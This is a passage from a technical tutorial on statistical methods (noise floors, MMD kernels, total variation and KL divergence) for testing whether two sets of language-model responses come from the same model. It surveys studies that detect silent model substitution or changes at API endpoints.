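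A longer time between runs raises the floor. Scores from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than scores from the same day. Vasilyev attributes most of this increase to the order of the items, which was the same for both runs on a given day but changed overnight. A floor measured with identical prompts would therefore be too low for comparisons where the order changes. After 25 days, the self-difference of the Claude and Gemini configurations had reached 0.46 to 0.62. That range is the appropriate floor for comparing one chatbot's answers from September with another's from October, and it is much closer to 0.67.

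Mistral's self-difference rose to about 1.0 over 25 days, more than the same-day difference between any two chatbots. Most of the rise came from the company moving the account to a new version of its chat service on 27 September. From that day, Mistral's comments were about three to four times as long and its scores were milder. Vasilyev also found two shorter episodes. On six days Claude Sonnet 5 gave a different date for the end of its training data and wrote longer comments, and on five days in the week before the release of Opus 5.5 both Opus 5 settings gave much more neutral scores.

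Comparing a model with itself over a long gap assumes that the model has not changed, and these episodes show that it may have. If it has, the "floor" includes the change the tester wants to detect. The developer can guard against this by plotting the distances by date. Ordinary variation should scatter around a steady level, whereas Mistral's scores dropped in one step and stayed down.

### A floor from only two runs

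Vasilyev had 30 same-day pairs for each configuration. Most testers have far fewer, and Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, acknowledges how little a single pair can support. Lee studied whether software that sends each question to the most suitable model could beat always using the best single model. Lee had 14 models answer 294 questions, then repeated the run with the same temperature (0), random seed and gateway. Of the 4,116 right-or-wrong scores, 221 (5.37%) changed.

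The number of changed scores varied widely around the average, both between models and between types of question. Gemini 3.7 Flash had no changed scores, while DeepSeek V4 Flash had 32 out of 294. Coding questions accounted for 73 of the changes and arithmetic questions for one, although each type contributed the same number of scores. A floor measured on another model or question set could therefore be badly wrong.

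All 4,116 scores come from the same two runs, and Lee says that two runs cannot distinguish a higher everyday rate of change from a gateway that worked poorly during one of them. One of the study's main conclusions depends on the exact rate. A fixed table that assigned a model to each type of question and language beat the best single model by 17 questions, or 5.78%. Lee counts this as a real difference because it exceeds the measured change rate of 5.37%. A second pair of runs with a change rate of 5.78% or more would have reversed that verdict.

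The comparison is also rough, as Lee acknowledges, because it compares a difference between two totals with a rate of individual changes, many of which cancel out in a total. Across all the models, 115 answers went from right to wrong and 106 from wrong to right. Claude Opus 5 changed on 11 questions, but its total only rose from 249 to 252. The rate of 5.37% is a reasonable floor for how often two sets of scores disagree, but it is much too strict for the difference between two accuracy figures. A more suitable floor for the 17-question lead would be how much that lead changes from run to run, but two runs give only one measurement of that.

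### Ratios of 32 to 65

A mismatch between a distance and its floor can also make a difference look far too large. In *Trust, but Verify*, Yuan, Snewin and colleagues (2025) wanted to catch operators in a shared computing network who run a different model from the one they promised. They asked three small models from 2024 twenty factual questions, 25 times each, and embedded the answers as vectors of 1,536 numbers. They report that the distances between models were 32 to 65 times the largest variation within any model.

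The two sides of that ratio use different formulas. The distance adds up the squared differences over all 1,536 coordinates and takes the square root. The variation, which the paper calls scatter, averages the squared deviations over the coordinates before taking the root, so it describes a typical single coordinate. This alone makes the ratio $\sqrt{1536}$, or about 39, times as large as it would be with the same formula on both sides. With matching formulas, the ratios of 32 to 65 become roughly 0.8 to 1.7.

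Those corrected figures are too pessimistic about detecting a difference between averages, because the scatter describes single answers while the distance compares averages of 25. The appropriate floor is $\sqrt{2\gamma/25}$, where γ is 1,536 times the squared scatter. The text gives the largest scatter as 0.0062, but the published ratios imply 0.0048, so each recalculated ratio is a range:

| Pair | Average distance | Published ratio | Distance divided by noise floor |
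|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B | 0.156 | 32.5 | 2.3–2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B | 0.313 | 65.2 | 4.6–5.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B | 0.314 | 65.4 | 4.6–5.9 |

The models still differ by more than chance, and the true ratios are probably somewhat higher, because the calculation applies the most variable model's scatter to every pair. But the margin is much smaller than "32 times" suggests. The published ratios also do not establish Yuan and colleagues' claim that an observer could easily tell which system produced a given answer. A single answer typically lay about 0.19 to 0.24 from its own model's average, further than the 0.156 between the two Gemma averages. The scatter of one coordinate would be the right basis for comparison only if answers varied equally in all 1,536 directions, and answers to a factual question probably vary in far fewer.

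In the paper's other experiment, two systems used the same Gemma model, one with a collection of documents about Paris and the other with a collection about London. Their average distance was 0.0862. The scatter within a collection was 0.0072, which corresponds to an answer variance of 0.08, the same as in the running example. With 25 answers, the floor is $\sqrt{0.16/25}=0.08$, so on an average question the two systems were hardly further apart than two runs of one system would be. The largest distance, 0.188 on a question about bridges in Paris, is well above the floor, so the documents probably did change some answers.

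### Noise from answers and noise from questions

Repeating a run on the same questions measures only part of the uncertainty. Wang separates prediction noise, which arises because a model can answer the same question differently, from data noise, which arises because the tester could have drawn different questions. For a score *A*, the variances add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}(A)=\underbrace{\mathbb E_x[\mathrm{Var}(A\mid x)]}_{\text{prediction}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_x(\mathbb E[A\mid x])}_{\text{data}}$$

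where *x* is a question. More replicates reduce the prediction noise in an average but leave the data noise alone. Suppose two models always give the same answer to a given question, and that one gets 50 out of 100 true-or-false questions right and the other 52. There is no prediction noise at all, yet another hundred questions could easily reverse the order, since either total would typically move by about 5.

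The noise floor covers only prediction noise. The developer also needs the interval from resampling questions, which covers data noise.

Data noise shrinks when both models answer the same questions and the tester compares them question by question. Models tend to find the same questions hard, so the shared difficulty cancels in the subtraction:

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B)=\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

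Wang gives approximate figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for two models that each solve about half:

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Smallest difference significant at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6% | 11% |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4% | 8% |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4% | 8% |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2% | 2–4% |

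Pairing or averaging alone helps only moderately, because pairing leaves the prediction noise and averaging leaves the data noise. Together they can reveal a difference about a quarter as large. Across many benchmarks, Wang found that prediction noise was usually larger than data noise once the questions were paired, so replicates are often a good use of the budget. The evidence comes from tests of correctness and may not carry over to distances between embeddings. DKPS already pairs the questions by subtracting matching rows, so the developer mainly has to choose how many replicates to collect.

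Wang also had to correct for small numbers of answers, using the same kind of subtraction that removes the squared floor. With five answers per question on a mathematics benchmark, uncorrected estimates of the data noise between pairs of models were typically off by 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

### Temperature zero

At temperature 0, as Helm and colleagues note, each model in theory has only one possible answer to every question. One answer per question is then enough to compute the distance exactly, with no floor. But this is the distance at temperature 0, where the two models may be much closer together or further apart than at the temperature customers will use.

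A test at temperature 0 compares only each model's top answer, so a distance of zero doesn't show that two models have the same distribution. For that, every possible answer would need to have the same probability under both models.

Lowering the temperature can also reduce prediction noise, which is the variation in a model's answers from run to run, while increasing data noise, which is the variation in the score due to the choice of questions. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that prediction noise was larger at temperature 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, but their total was similar. At the lower temperature, a model tends to nearly always get a question right if it got it right 70% of the time before, and nearly always get it wrong if it got it right only 30% of the time.

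In practice, noise in the serving system often keeps the floor above zero even at temperature 0, as Lee's changed scores show. So a tester who uses temperature 0 still has to run the self-comparison.

Another shortcut is to fix the random seed at a normal temperature. This leaves the model's average behaviour unchanged, but Wang warns that it controls the noise only for exactly the same model. Two runs with the same seed may match word for word, which would misleadingly put the floor at zero. When the developer compares two different models, their answers are still chance draws from their own distributions, and sharing a seed doesn't make those draws match. The batches in a self-comparison should therefore use different seeds.

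## Testing whether two sets of responses come from the same model

The noise floor shows roughly how large a distance chance can produce, and the permutation test turns a distance into a p-value. The test works with any distance, but with some distances it needs far more answers to detect the same change. Many researchers who test language models use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which requires only a rule for scoring how similar two answers are. This rule can compare the text directly, so the tester doesn't need an encoder.

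### MMD for a yes-or-no question

The similarity rule is the kernel, written *k*. Squared MMD adds up the average similarity within each model's answers and subtracts twice the average similarity across the two models:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb E\,k(X,X')+\mathbb E\,k(Y,Y')-2\,\mathbb E\,k(X,Y)$$

Here *X* and *X′* are independent answers from one model, and *Y* and *Y′* are independent answers from the other. Suppose the first model answers "yes" to a question 70% of the time and "no" otherwise, while the second answers "yes" 50% of the time. The exact-match kernel is 1 if two answers are identical and 0 if they are not, so the average similarity is the probability that two answers match:

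- two answers from the first model: 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58
- two answers from the second model: 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50
- one answer from each: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.50

The squared MMD is 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08, and its square root is 0.283. With this kernel, the squared MMD also equals the sum of the squared differences in probability, 0.2² + (−0.2)² = 0.08.

Papers use the name MMD for both the distance and its square. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) uses it for the unsquared distance, here 0.283, while Gao and colleagues use it for the square, here 0.08. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines the unsquared distance but tests with the square. The choice doesn't affect the p-value, but a reader who compares 0.08 from one paper with 0.283 from another could wrongly conclude that the second pair of models is over three times as far apart.

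Only the unsquared version obeys the triangle inequality, although Gao and colleagues state that their squared version does too. If a third model says "yes" 30% of the time, its squared distance is 0.08 from the second model and 0.32 from the first. The first and second models are also 0.08 apart, so the direct distance of 0.32 is twice the total by way of the second model. The unsquared distances are 0.283, 0.283 and 0.566, so the direct distance equals the sum of the other two, which the inequality allows.

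The number of questions can also change the scale, as it does with DKPS. Suppose there are 20 questions with two possible answers each, and on every question one model gives the first answer 70% of the time and the other gives it 50% of the time. The average squared MMD is then 0.08. The formula in *AgentProv* pools all the answers before computing frequencies, which divides this average by the number of questions and gives 0.004.

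### What string kernels can miss

Most answers are longer than one word, and for these the kernel makes more difference. Gao and colleagues compared the exact-match kernel with two others. The Hamming kernel counts the positions at which both answers have the same token. The all-substrings kernel counts shared runs of tokens of every length. The table compares three sentences with "the shop opens at nine", treating each word as one token:

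| Second sentence | Exact match | Hamming | All substrings |
|---|---|---|---|
| the shop opens at nine | 1 | 5 | 15 |
| the shop opens at ten | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| yes the shop opens at nine | 0 | 0 | 15 |

The exact-match kernel can in principle detect any difference, but it may fail when there are only a few long answers to compare. If no reply repeats, the estimated distance is zero, even if one model writes in English and the other in French.

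The all-substrings kernel can also detect any difference in principle, and it still matches a sentence that has shifted by one word. But it is slow to compute, and in Gao and colleagues' simulations it needed more answers than the Hamming kernel to reach the same power.

The Hamming kernel is quick to compute but misses how words combine, as in the cats and dogs example. It also treats two sentences as unrelated if they differ only by an extra word at the start of one. It overstates the similarity of short answers because Gao and colleagues pad them to the length limit with a special token. Two five-token answers under a 50-token limit therefore match in at least 45 positions, whatever their content.

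None of the three kernels is based on meaning, so a harmless rewording can count for more than a wrong fact. But changing a refund period from 30 days to 14 always means one fewer match under the Hamming kernel, whereas an encoder may represent the two answers almost identically. The developer can also use a kernel based only on whether each answer passes an automatic check, such as giving the refund period as 30 days. The test will then detect only changes in how often the answers pass.

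### A test of Llama services in 2024

Gao and colleagues first tried their method, Model Equality Testing, on models they had altered themselves. They tested quantized and watermarked versions of five models from the Llama and Mistral families against the official full-precision weights. The prompts were 25 openings of Wikipedia articles in five languages, each 100 characters long, which the models continued for up to 50 tokens at temperature 1.

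With about ten answers per prompt, the Hamming test had a median power of 77.4%. It had much less power to detect fp16, which stores each weight in 16 bits instead of 32.

The test was also sensitive to light fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama-3 8B on 1,000 texts at a low learning rate. After one pass through the data, or 42 training steps, the test detected the change more than half the time, even when the training texts were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

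Replacing one model with another was usually easier to detect. Among 13 models, the test detected every replacement in every trial, except between members of the Llama family. It distinguished Llama-3.1 8B from Llama-3.1 70B only 75% of the time, although the second is almost nine times as large. Because the models split text into tokens differently, these comparisons used characters instead, which lowered the test's power.

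The researchers then tested 31 commercial endpoints that nine companies ran for four Llama models in summer 2024. They accepted both full precision and fp16 as faithful versions, and rejected an endpoint only if its answers differed from both at the 0.01 level. They repeated each test on ten samples and counted an endpoint as failing if they rejected it in at least half of the tests. Eleven of the 31 failed. Coding problems and general instructions produced more failures than the Wikipedia prompts. A single test cost at most $0.93.

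Because MMD measures distance, the study also used it to estimate how far each endpoint was from the reference. On the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was 0.03 from the official weights. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a different model, was also 0.03 from them, and two other small models were 0.04 away. These are squared distances, and their square roots are about 0.17 and 0.20.

Perplexity may still have been serving the same model. The published examples suggest that its answers varied less, since all three continuations of one text named the same publisher and year. Lowering the temperature can have this effect without changing the weights. In the yes-or-no example, lowering it from 1 to 0.5 would raise the first model's share of "yes" answers from 70% to 84%, which alone produces a squared MMD of 0.042.

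The distance also predicted differences in quality only moderately well. On the coding problems, it explained 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between two versions ($R^2$ = 0.392). Some pairs were far apart but had almost the same accuracy, often because both versions solved fewer than 10% of the problems. In one such pair, Perplexity's endpoint wrote incorrect code while a heavily quantized version wrote nonsense.

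### Detecting a single step of training

To compare the sensitivity of different tests, researchers need model changes of known size. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues created TinyChange, a benchmark that uses 58 altered copies of a model. Some copies were trained for a further 1 to 512 steps, using one example per step. Others had random noise added to their weights, or had between about 0.1% and 100% of their weights removed.

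Their own method, log-probability tracking, needs grey-box access. It sends the single letter "x", asks for one token, and records the logarithms of the probabilities that the API returns for the most likely tokens. After ten requests to each version, it averages these values for each token and computes

$$S=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\bigr|$$

where $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the two versions' averages for token *i*, and *n* is the number of tokens. A permutation test then gives the p-value.

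Probabilities contain much more information than sampled text. If a model's first token is "yes" with probability 0.7, a single request returns that probability almost exactly. A tester with only the text would need about 100 answers to estimate the probability to within 9 percentage points.

The researchers compared three methods on altered copies of five small models. The AUC is how often a method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is guessing. The costs assume one sample per hour at GPT-4.1 prices:

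| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The intervals for the top two AUCs overlap, so the clearer advantage of log-probability tracking over the algebra questions is its lower price. Log-probability tracking detected a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. It also reliably detected the removal of one weight in a thousand, whereas Model Equality Testing needed half the weights to be removed. All three methods had trouble with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small addition to the model. One step of LoRA changed the weights of one test model about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning did.

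Most endpoints don't return probabilities, but a tester can get similar sensitivity from text by choosing prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues find such prompts by sending many very short ones three times each at temperature 0 and keeping those that produce more than one first token. They collect 50 reference answers to each of five of these prompts, and each later test needs only three new answers per prompt.

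On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, this method reached an AUC of 0.90 at $2.20 a year for a complete test every hour. For the same money, Model Equality Testing at temperature 0 reached 0.61, and it needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. In a survey of 131 endpoints, the researchers found at least one suitable prompt on 78%. Two other endpoints could not be tested because the API hid the model's reasoning, and with it the first token.

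### When an honest service fails the test

A very sensitive test also detects differences that don't come from replacing the model. Wang and colleagues ran five small models with and without a system prompt, keeping the weights the same. They tried three system prompts: a single space, "You are a helpful assistant." and a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. Model Equality Testing detected a difference in 10 of the 15 comparisons. The text had changed in those 10 cases, but it would have been wrong to conclude from this that the model had been replaced.

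*AgentProv* tries to avoid this by testing which tools a model chooses. Each of 20 tasks offers several tools that would do the job equally well, such as three calendar services, and the tester asks the model to do each task 50 times. The exact-match kernel works well here because each task has only a few possible choices. The test distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 models and never found a difference between a model and itself. In the system-prompt experiment it gave one false alarm in 15 trials, but with so few trials the true rate could be as high as about 30%.

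Of nine commercial endpoints, *AgentProv* rejected two and the text-based Model Equality Testing rejected eight. Five of the nine reported more input tokens than the tester had sent, which suggests a hidden system prompt. The text-based test's rejections may therefore include false alarms, but nobody outside the companies knows what the endpoints were serving. *AgentProv* may have missed real changes that did not affect the choice of tools.

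Short answers do not by themselves protect a test from changed settings. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to pick from fixed lists of letters, numbers or colours. They put each of five questions 50 times to the service and compare the counts with 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted endpoint. Each question gives its own p-value, $p_j$, and the Cauchy combination test merges the *J* p-values into one:

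$$T=\frac1J\sum_{j=1}^{J}\tan\!\left[\pi\left(\tfrac12-p_j\right)\right],\qquad p=\frac12-\frac{\arctan T}{\pi}$$

A very small p-value becomes a very large term, so a change on one question can still be detected. If one p-value is 0.001 and the other four are 0.5, the combined p-value is 0.005. The developer could combine tests on separate customer questions this way to avoid diluting such a change by averaging distances.

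With 16 current models, the method clearly distinguished all 240 combinations of claimed and substituted model from honest service. But it also often rejected the correct model when its settings were changed. When Miao and colleagues asked for direct, lower-case or JSON answers, or told the model to choose evenly, the method rejected DeepSeek's model at least 99% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of the time under each of the milder changes, such as a neutral system prompt. *KBF* (2026), which uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, detected all 155 substitutions it tested and rejected none of 16 unchanged endpoints. That result is still compatible with a false positive rate of up to 17%, because so few unchanged endpoints were tested.

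### Allowing for acceptable settings

A tester can also widen the null hypothesis to include every setting they consider legitimate, which is called a composite null. Gao and colleagues used a small one that accepted two levels of precision. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, accept 16 to 19 configurations of the claimed model, including different temperatures, a default system prompt and penalties for repeated words. For each configuration, they run simulations with the claimed model and find the score that 95% of the simulations stay within. They use the highest of these scores as the threshold.

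A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but reduces power. The researchers simulated a provider that secretly sends 10% of requests to a cheaper model, and gave each test 200 answers. With the new threshold, Model Equality Testing had no power. It had only two answers per prompt, fewer than its designers intended, but it also had no power in a separate check with ten per prompt, for either of the two substitute models tried.

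The rank test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) also had no power. For each prompt, it takes one answer from the API and 100 from a local copy of the model, scores them by how highly the local copy ranks their tokens, and finds the API answer's position when all the answers are sorted by score. If the API and the local copy use the same model and settings, every position is equally likely. A change to either the model or the settings makes some positions more common than others.

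Mei and colleagues instead look for individual answers that the claimed model would be unlikely to write. They run the model's weights locally and compute, for each answer,

$$z=\frac{\sum_t (s_t-H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t\sigma_t^2}}$$

where $s_t$ is how surprising token *t* is under the claimed model, $H_t$ is how surprising the model's own tokens are on average at that point, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of that surprise. They first choose the temperature that brings the *z* scores closest to zero overall, which removes most of the effect of an unusual setting. Then they count the answers with *z* above 3. A changed temperature shifts all the answers together, while a secret substitute leaves a few very unusual ones.

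On 26 ordinary commercial endpoints for two models, the false positive rate never exceeded 6.9%. In 13 of 16 combinations of claimed model, substitute and request settings, the test detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time. It almost never detected one older version of the same model, Qwen3.6-27B, when that version ran on its developer's own platform and gave long answers.

The result also depends on which settings the tester counts as legitimate. Without repetition penalties in the pool, the false positive rate for the model developer's own endpoint rose to 26.9% on short answers. Even with the full pool, the test flagged one endpoint, which openly adds its own system prompt, in 79% of trials with short answers and 99% with long ones. The customer-service developer should therefore decide beforehand which changes are acceptable, run the old model under those settings while it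 is still available, and include the responses in the null hypothesis.

### Access, cost and sensitivity

The choice of test depends mainly on what the tester can obtain. The costs in the table cover the requests but not the collection of reference answers:

| Test | Needs | Cost | Smallest or hardest change detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text | Under $1 per test | 42 training steps, more than half the time |
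| Log-probability tracking | Token probabilities | $0.14 a year, one sample per hour | One training step |
| Nearly tied prompts | Text at temperature 0 | $2.20 a year, one test per hour | One training step (AUC 0.87) |
| *AgentProv* | Tool choices | Under $1 for 1,000 requests | Replacement by a related model |
| Miao and colleagues | Text | $0.003–0.048 for 250 requests | Replacement by a related model |
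| *API-TAIL* | Text and the model's weights | Under $0.16 for 200 requests, plus 2–8 minutes on a graphics processor | 10% of requests sent elsewhere |

These results come from different models and false positive rates, so the last column can't be used to rank the tests. The prompt also affects what a test can detect. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tried to detect when a small model was switched from 16-bit to 4-bit precision. On a prompt with varied answers, it estimated that detecting the switch would take about 72 requests if one request in ten was affected. On a prompt with little variation, the signal was barely above the false positive rate.

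*DiFR* (2025) checks the output token by token against what a trusted copy of the model would produce with the same random seed, whereas tests such as Model Equality Testing compare whole distributions. The token-by-token check requires sharing the seed with the provider, which customers of an ordinary API can seldom do.

### Statistical significance and practical importance

A detector that notices one step of training can establish that two systems differ, but the customers of a shop would hardly notice such a step. The yes-or-no example shows how strongly the p-value depends on the number of answers. Suppose the observed shares of "yes" are exactly those in the first column:

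| Share of "yes" | Answers per model | Squared MMD | Average squared MMD between two runs of the 50% model | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 50% | 20 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| 70% and 50% | 100 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| 51% and 50% | 100,000 | 0.0002 | 0.00001 | below 0.00001 |

The difference of 20 percentage points isn't significant with 20 answers per model, but the difference of one point is highly significant with 100,000. With enough answers, almost any real difference becomes significant if the kernel can detect it. Two versions of a deployed model rarely have exactly the same distribution, so a tester who collects many answers should expect to reject the null hypothesis.

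An hourly test of a live service at the 5% level would raise about 438 false alarms a year even if the service never changed. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues therefore reported a change only when their score was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also above a fixed minimum, which they chose in order to ignore small shifts.

In tests with nearly tied prompts, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues required a large change that lasted at least four days. With three answers per test, a prompt with two equally likely tokens gives the same token three times in a quarter of tests, so a single odd result is weak evidence of a change. Both teams relied on the size and persistence of a change, which a p-value does not measure.

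A small sample creates the opposite problem, because the test can miss a real difference. If two models truly say "yes" 70% and 50% of the time, a permutation test with 20 answers from each detects the difference only about one time in six. With 100 answers from each, it does so about four times in five. In *AgentProv*, Wang and colleagues tested the same 630 pairs of different models with several sample sizes. With five tasks and five answers per task, the test found a difference in only 37% of the pairs. With 20 tasks and 50 answers per task, it found a difference in every pair.

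The developer can estimate the power of a planned test before autumn. While the spring model is available, the developer can edit its system prompt to create a change that would matter, such as a wrong refund period in one answer out of ten, and collect a second set of answers. The developer can then run the test on many random subsets of the two sets to estimate how often it would detect that change. If it detects the change only 30% of the time, a non-significant result in autumn will be very weak evidence that the refund answers have stayed the same.

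Showing that a difference matters requires evidence beyond the test itself. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 endpoints from unofficial resellers of well-known models and found that 11 failed a test of the model's identity. The researchers treat a failure as support for the claim that another model was substituted, not proof, and do not infer a cause from a difference in behaviour alone. Their strongest evidence of harm came from a medical examination benchmark, on which Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.8% correctly through Google's API but only about 37% through the resellers.

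The developer should report the distance, its interval and the number of answers alongside any p-value. Comparing the distance with those of reference pairs can then show whether it is large or small, and an equivalence test can check whether it is small enough to accept.

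## Distances whose units can be read directly

A squared MMD of 0.08 or an embedding distance of 0.354 is hard to interpret without knowing the kernel, the encoder and the formula. Total variation distance and Kullback–Leibler divergence, two older measures from probability theory, use only the probabilities that the two models give to each possible answer. Their values show how easily an observer could tell the models apart, but they are hard to compute from text alone.

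### Total variation as a guessing game

Total variation distance (TV) adds up the differences in probability over all possible answers and halves the sum:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_y |P(y)-Q(y)|$$

The total variation (TV) distance between two models is 0 when they have the same distribution over answers and 1 when they never give the same answer. If two models can only answer a question "yes" or "no", and one says "yes" 50% of the time and the other 55%, their TV distance is 0.05.

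Suppose someone flips a fair coin to choose one of the two models and shows a guesser a single answer from it. A guesser who knows both models' exact probabilities does best by naming the model that gives this answer the higher probability. This guess is right (1 + TV)/2 of the time. In the example, the guesser names the 55% model after a "yes" and the 50% model after a "no". The guesser is right 55% of the time when the answer came from the first model and 50% of the time when it came from the second, or 52.5% overall.

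TV also limits how much any particular behaviour can have changed. If the spring and autumn models are 0.05 apart on customer questions, the share of answers with a wrong refund period can have risen by at most 5 percentage points, and the same limit applies to rude answers or any other kind. In *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, Price, Tian and colleagues (2026) mention that a TV of 0.01 also means one could pair up the two models' answers so that 99% of the pairs are identical.

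When the guesser also sees the question, the TV for a question set is the average of the TVs for its questions. An average of 0.05 could mean a slight difference on every question or total disagreement on one question in twenty.

The picture changes when the guesser sees many answers from the same model. In the yes-or-no example, the best strategy is to count the "yes" answers and name the 55% model if their share is above about 52.5%:

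| Independent answers shown | 1 | 20 | 100 | 400 | 1,100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best guesser is right | 52.5% | 59% | 69% | 84% | 95% |

With 1,100 answers, the share of "yes" typically varies by only 1.5 points by chance, so it seldom falls on the wrong side of the cut-off, whether the true share is 50% or 55%. The TV is 0.05 between single answers but about 0.90 between batches of 1,100. Anyone reporting a TV therefore needs to state what the guesser sees. The first column is close to the situation of a customer who asks one question, while a provider with a month of logs has more answers than the last column covers.

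### Kullback–Leibler divergence as evidence

TV doesn't add up in a simple way as answers accumulate, but Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence does. It measures the average evidence that one answer provides about which model wrote it. In the example, a "no" multiplies the odds in favour of the 50% model by 0.50/0.45, or 1.11, and a "yes" multiplies them by 0.50/0.55, or 0.91. KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor when the answers really come from the first model:

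$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

Here it is 0.5 × ln(0.50/0.55) + 0.5 × ln(0.50/0.45), or about 0.005 nats. The unit is the nat for natural logarithms and the bit for base-2 logarithms, and one nat is 1.44 bits. One bit of evidence doubles the odds.

Evidence from independent answers is additive, so 1,100 answers provide about 5.5 nats on average, or odds of roughly 250 to 1. The total varies between batches with a standard deviation of 3.3 nats, and about one batch in twenty favours the wrong model, which agrees with the 95% in the table.

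KL divergence can differ between the two directions, and it can be infinite. If the spring model could never have given 1% of the autumn model's answers, one such answer is enough to identify the autumn model as its source, and the divergence of the autumn model from the spring model is infinite, even if their TV is only 0.01. Price and colleagues point out that ordinary settings can cause this, for example when one service samples from the 20 most likely tokens and another from the 30 most likely.

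Pinsker's inequality connects the two measures:

$$\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$$

A divergence of 0.02 nats thus implies a TV of at most 0.1, so someone guessing which model produced a single answer can be right at most 55% of the time. A small TV does not guarantee a small divergence, as the infinite case shows.

Before using Pinsker's inequality, a reader has to check whether a reported divergence is per token or per answer. The divergence for a whole answer is the sum of the average divergences at each of its tokens. At 0.02 nats per token, a 200-token answer has a divergence of 4 nats. The inequality then gives an upper limit of 1.41 on TV, which is uninformative because TV never exceeds 1.

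Some researchers divide by the number of bytes instead, because models that split text into different tokens can still be compared byte by byte. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) reports a median of 0.12 bits per byte between copies of one small model that differed only in their random training seed. The texts averaged 972 bytes, so this is about 117 bits per text. The per-byte figure suggests that the models are nearly identical, but the per-text figure suggests that one text would be enough to tell them apart.

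### Estimating TV from a model's probabilities

Nobody can add up the differences over all possible long answers, because there are too many. Price and colleagues avoid the sum by sampling. They draw half the answers from each model, look up the probability of each answer *x* under both models, π and μ, and average the quantity

$$\frac{|\pi(x)-\mu(x)|}{\pi(x)+\mu(x)}$$

The expected value of this average is the TV. If one model is three times as likely as the other to give an answer, the quantity for that answer is 0.5, and an ideal guesser would be right about which model gave it 75% of the time. Because the quantity is always between 0 and 1, 738 answers are enough, by a standard bound, to estimate TV to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, however long the answers are.

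This guarantee requires exact probabilities. Price and colleagues also give methods for weaker access. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of requests grows as follows, where *n* is the answer length in tokens, ε the permitted error, σ the relative noise in the probabilities and *K* the largest number of tokens that can come next at any point:

| Access | Requests needed |
|---|---|
| Exact probabilities | $n/\varepsilon^2$ |
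| Noisy probabilities | $(n+n^2\sigma^2)/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Sampled tokens only | $n^2K/\varepsilon^2$ |

Even the last row assumes that the tester can supply any opening text and ask for the next token. On an artificial problem with a known answer, sampling needed about 600 times as many requests as using exact probabilities to reach the same accuracy. On real models, a simple version of the sampling method recovered only a small part of the distance, even with 250,000 samples per answer.

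### How serving changes the distance

Price and colleagues applied their method to vLLM and SGLang, two programs for running language models on servers. Both ran the same weights of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, at temperature 1. Each program generated 512 continuations of 500 tokens for the prompt "Tell me a story about a robot learning to paint", sampling each token from the 20 most likely. The estimated TV was 0.586, so an ideal guesser who saw one story would correctly identify the program that generated it 79% of the time.

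This does not mean that readers would notice a difference. Where both programs allowed the chosen token, its probability typically differed by only about 5% between them. If these differences are independent, a 500-token story is typically about three times as likely under one program as under the other. About half of the 0.586 came from stories with at least one token outside the other program's top 20. The KL estimate for those stories is infinite.

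The TV fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when each program could choose from the 100 most likely tokens instead of the 5 most likely. It also varied across six prompts, from 0.37 for a coding task to 0.59 for the story, probably because the model is more certain of each token when it writes code.

Server load also matters, as the 80 different answers about Richard Feynman showed. Price and colleagues kept the stories fixed and recomputed their probabilities in batches of 256 and of 1,024, which gave distances of 0.363 and 0.423. They attribute the drop from the original 0.586 to batching alone, but part of it may come from the number of candidate tokens allowed, which was 20 in the original and 100 in the recomputation. The gap between 0.363 and 0.423 is a cleaner measure of the effect of batch size.

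A program can also return slightly different probabilities each time it scores the same text. This noise inflates the estimated distance, as it does with averaged embeddings, but averaging repeated scores removes the excess. In one test, the researchers compared two settings that turned out to run the same code. The estimated distance fell with more repeats until it reached the level found when comparing a setting with itself. For two settings that computed differently, it levelled off at a positive value.

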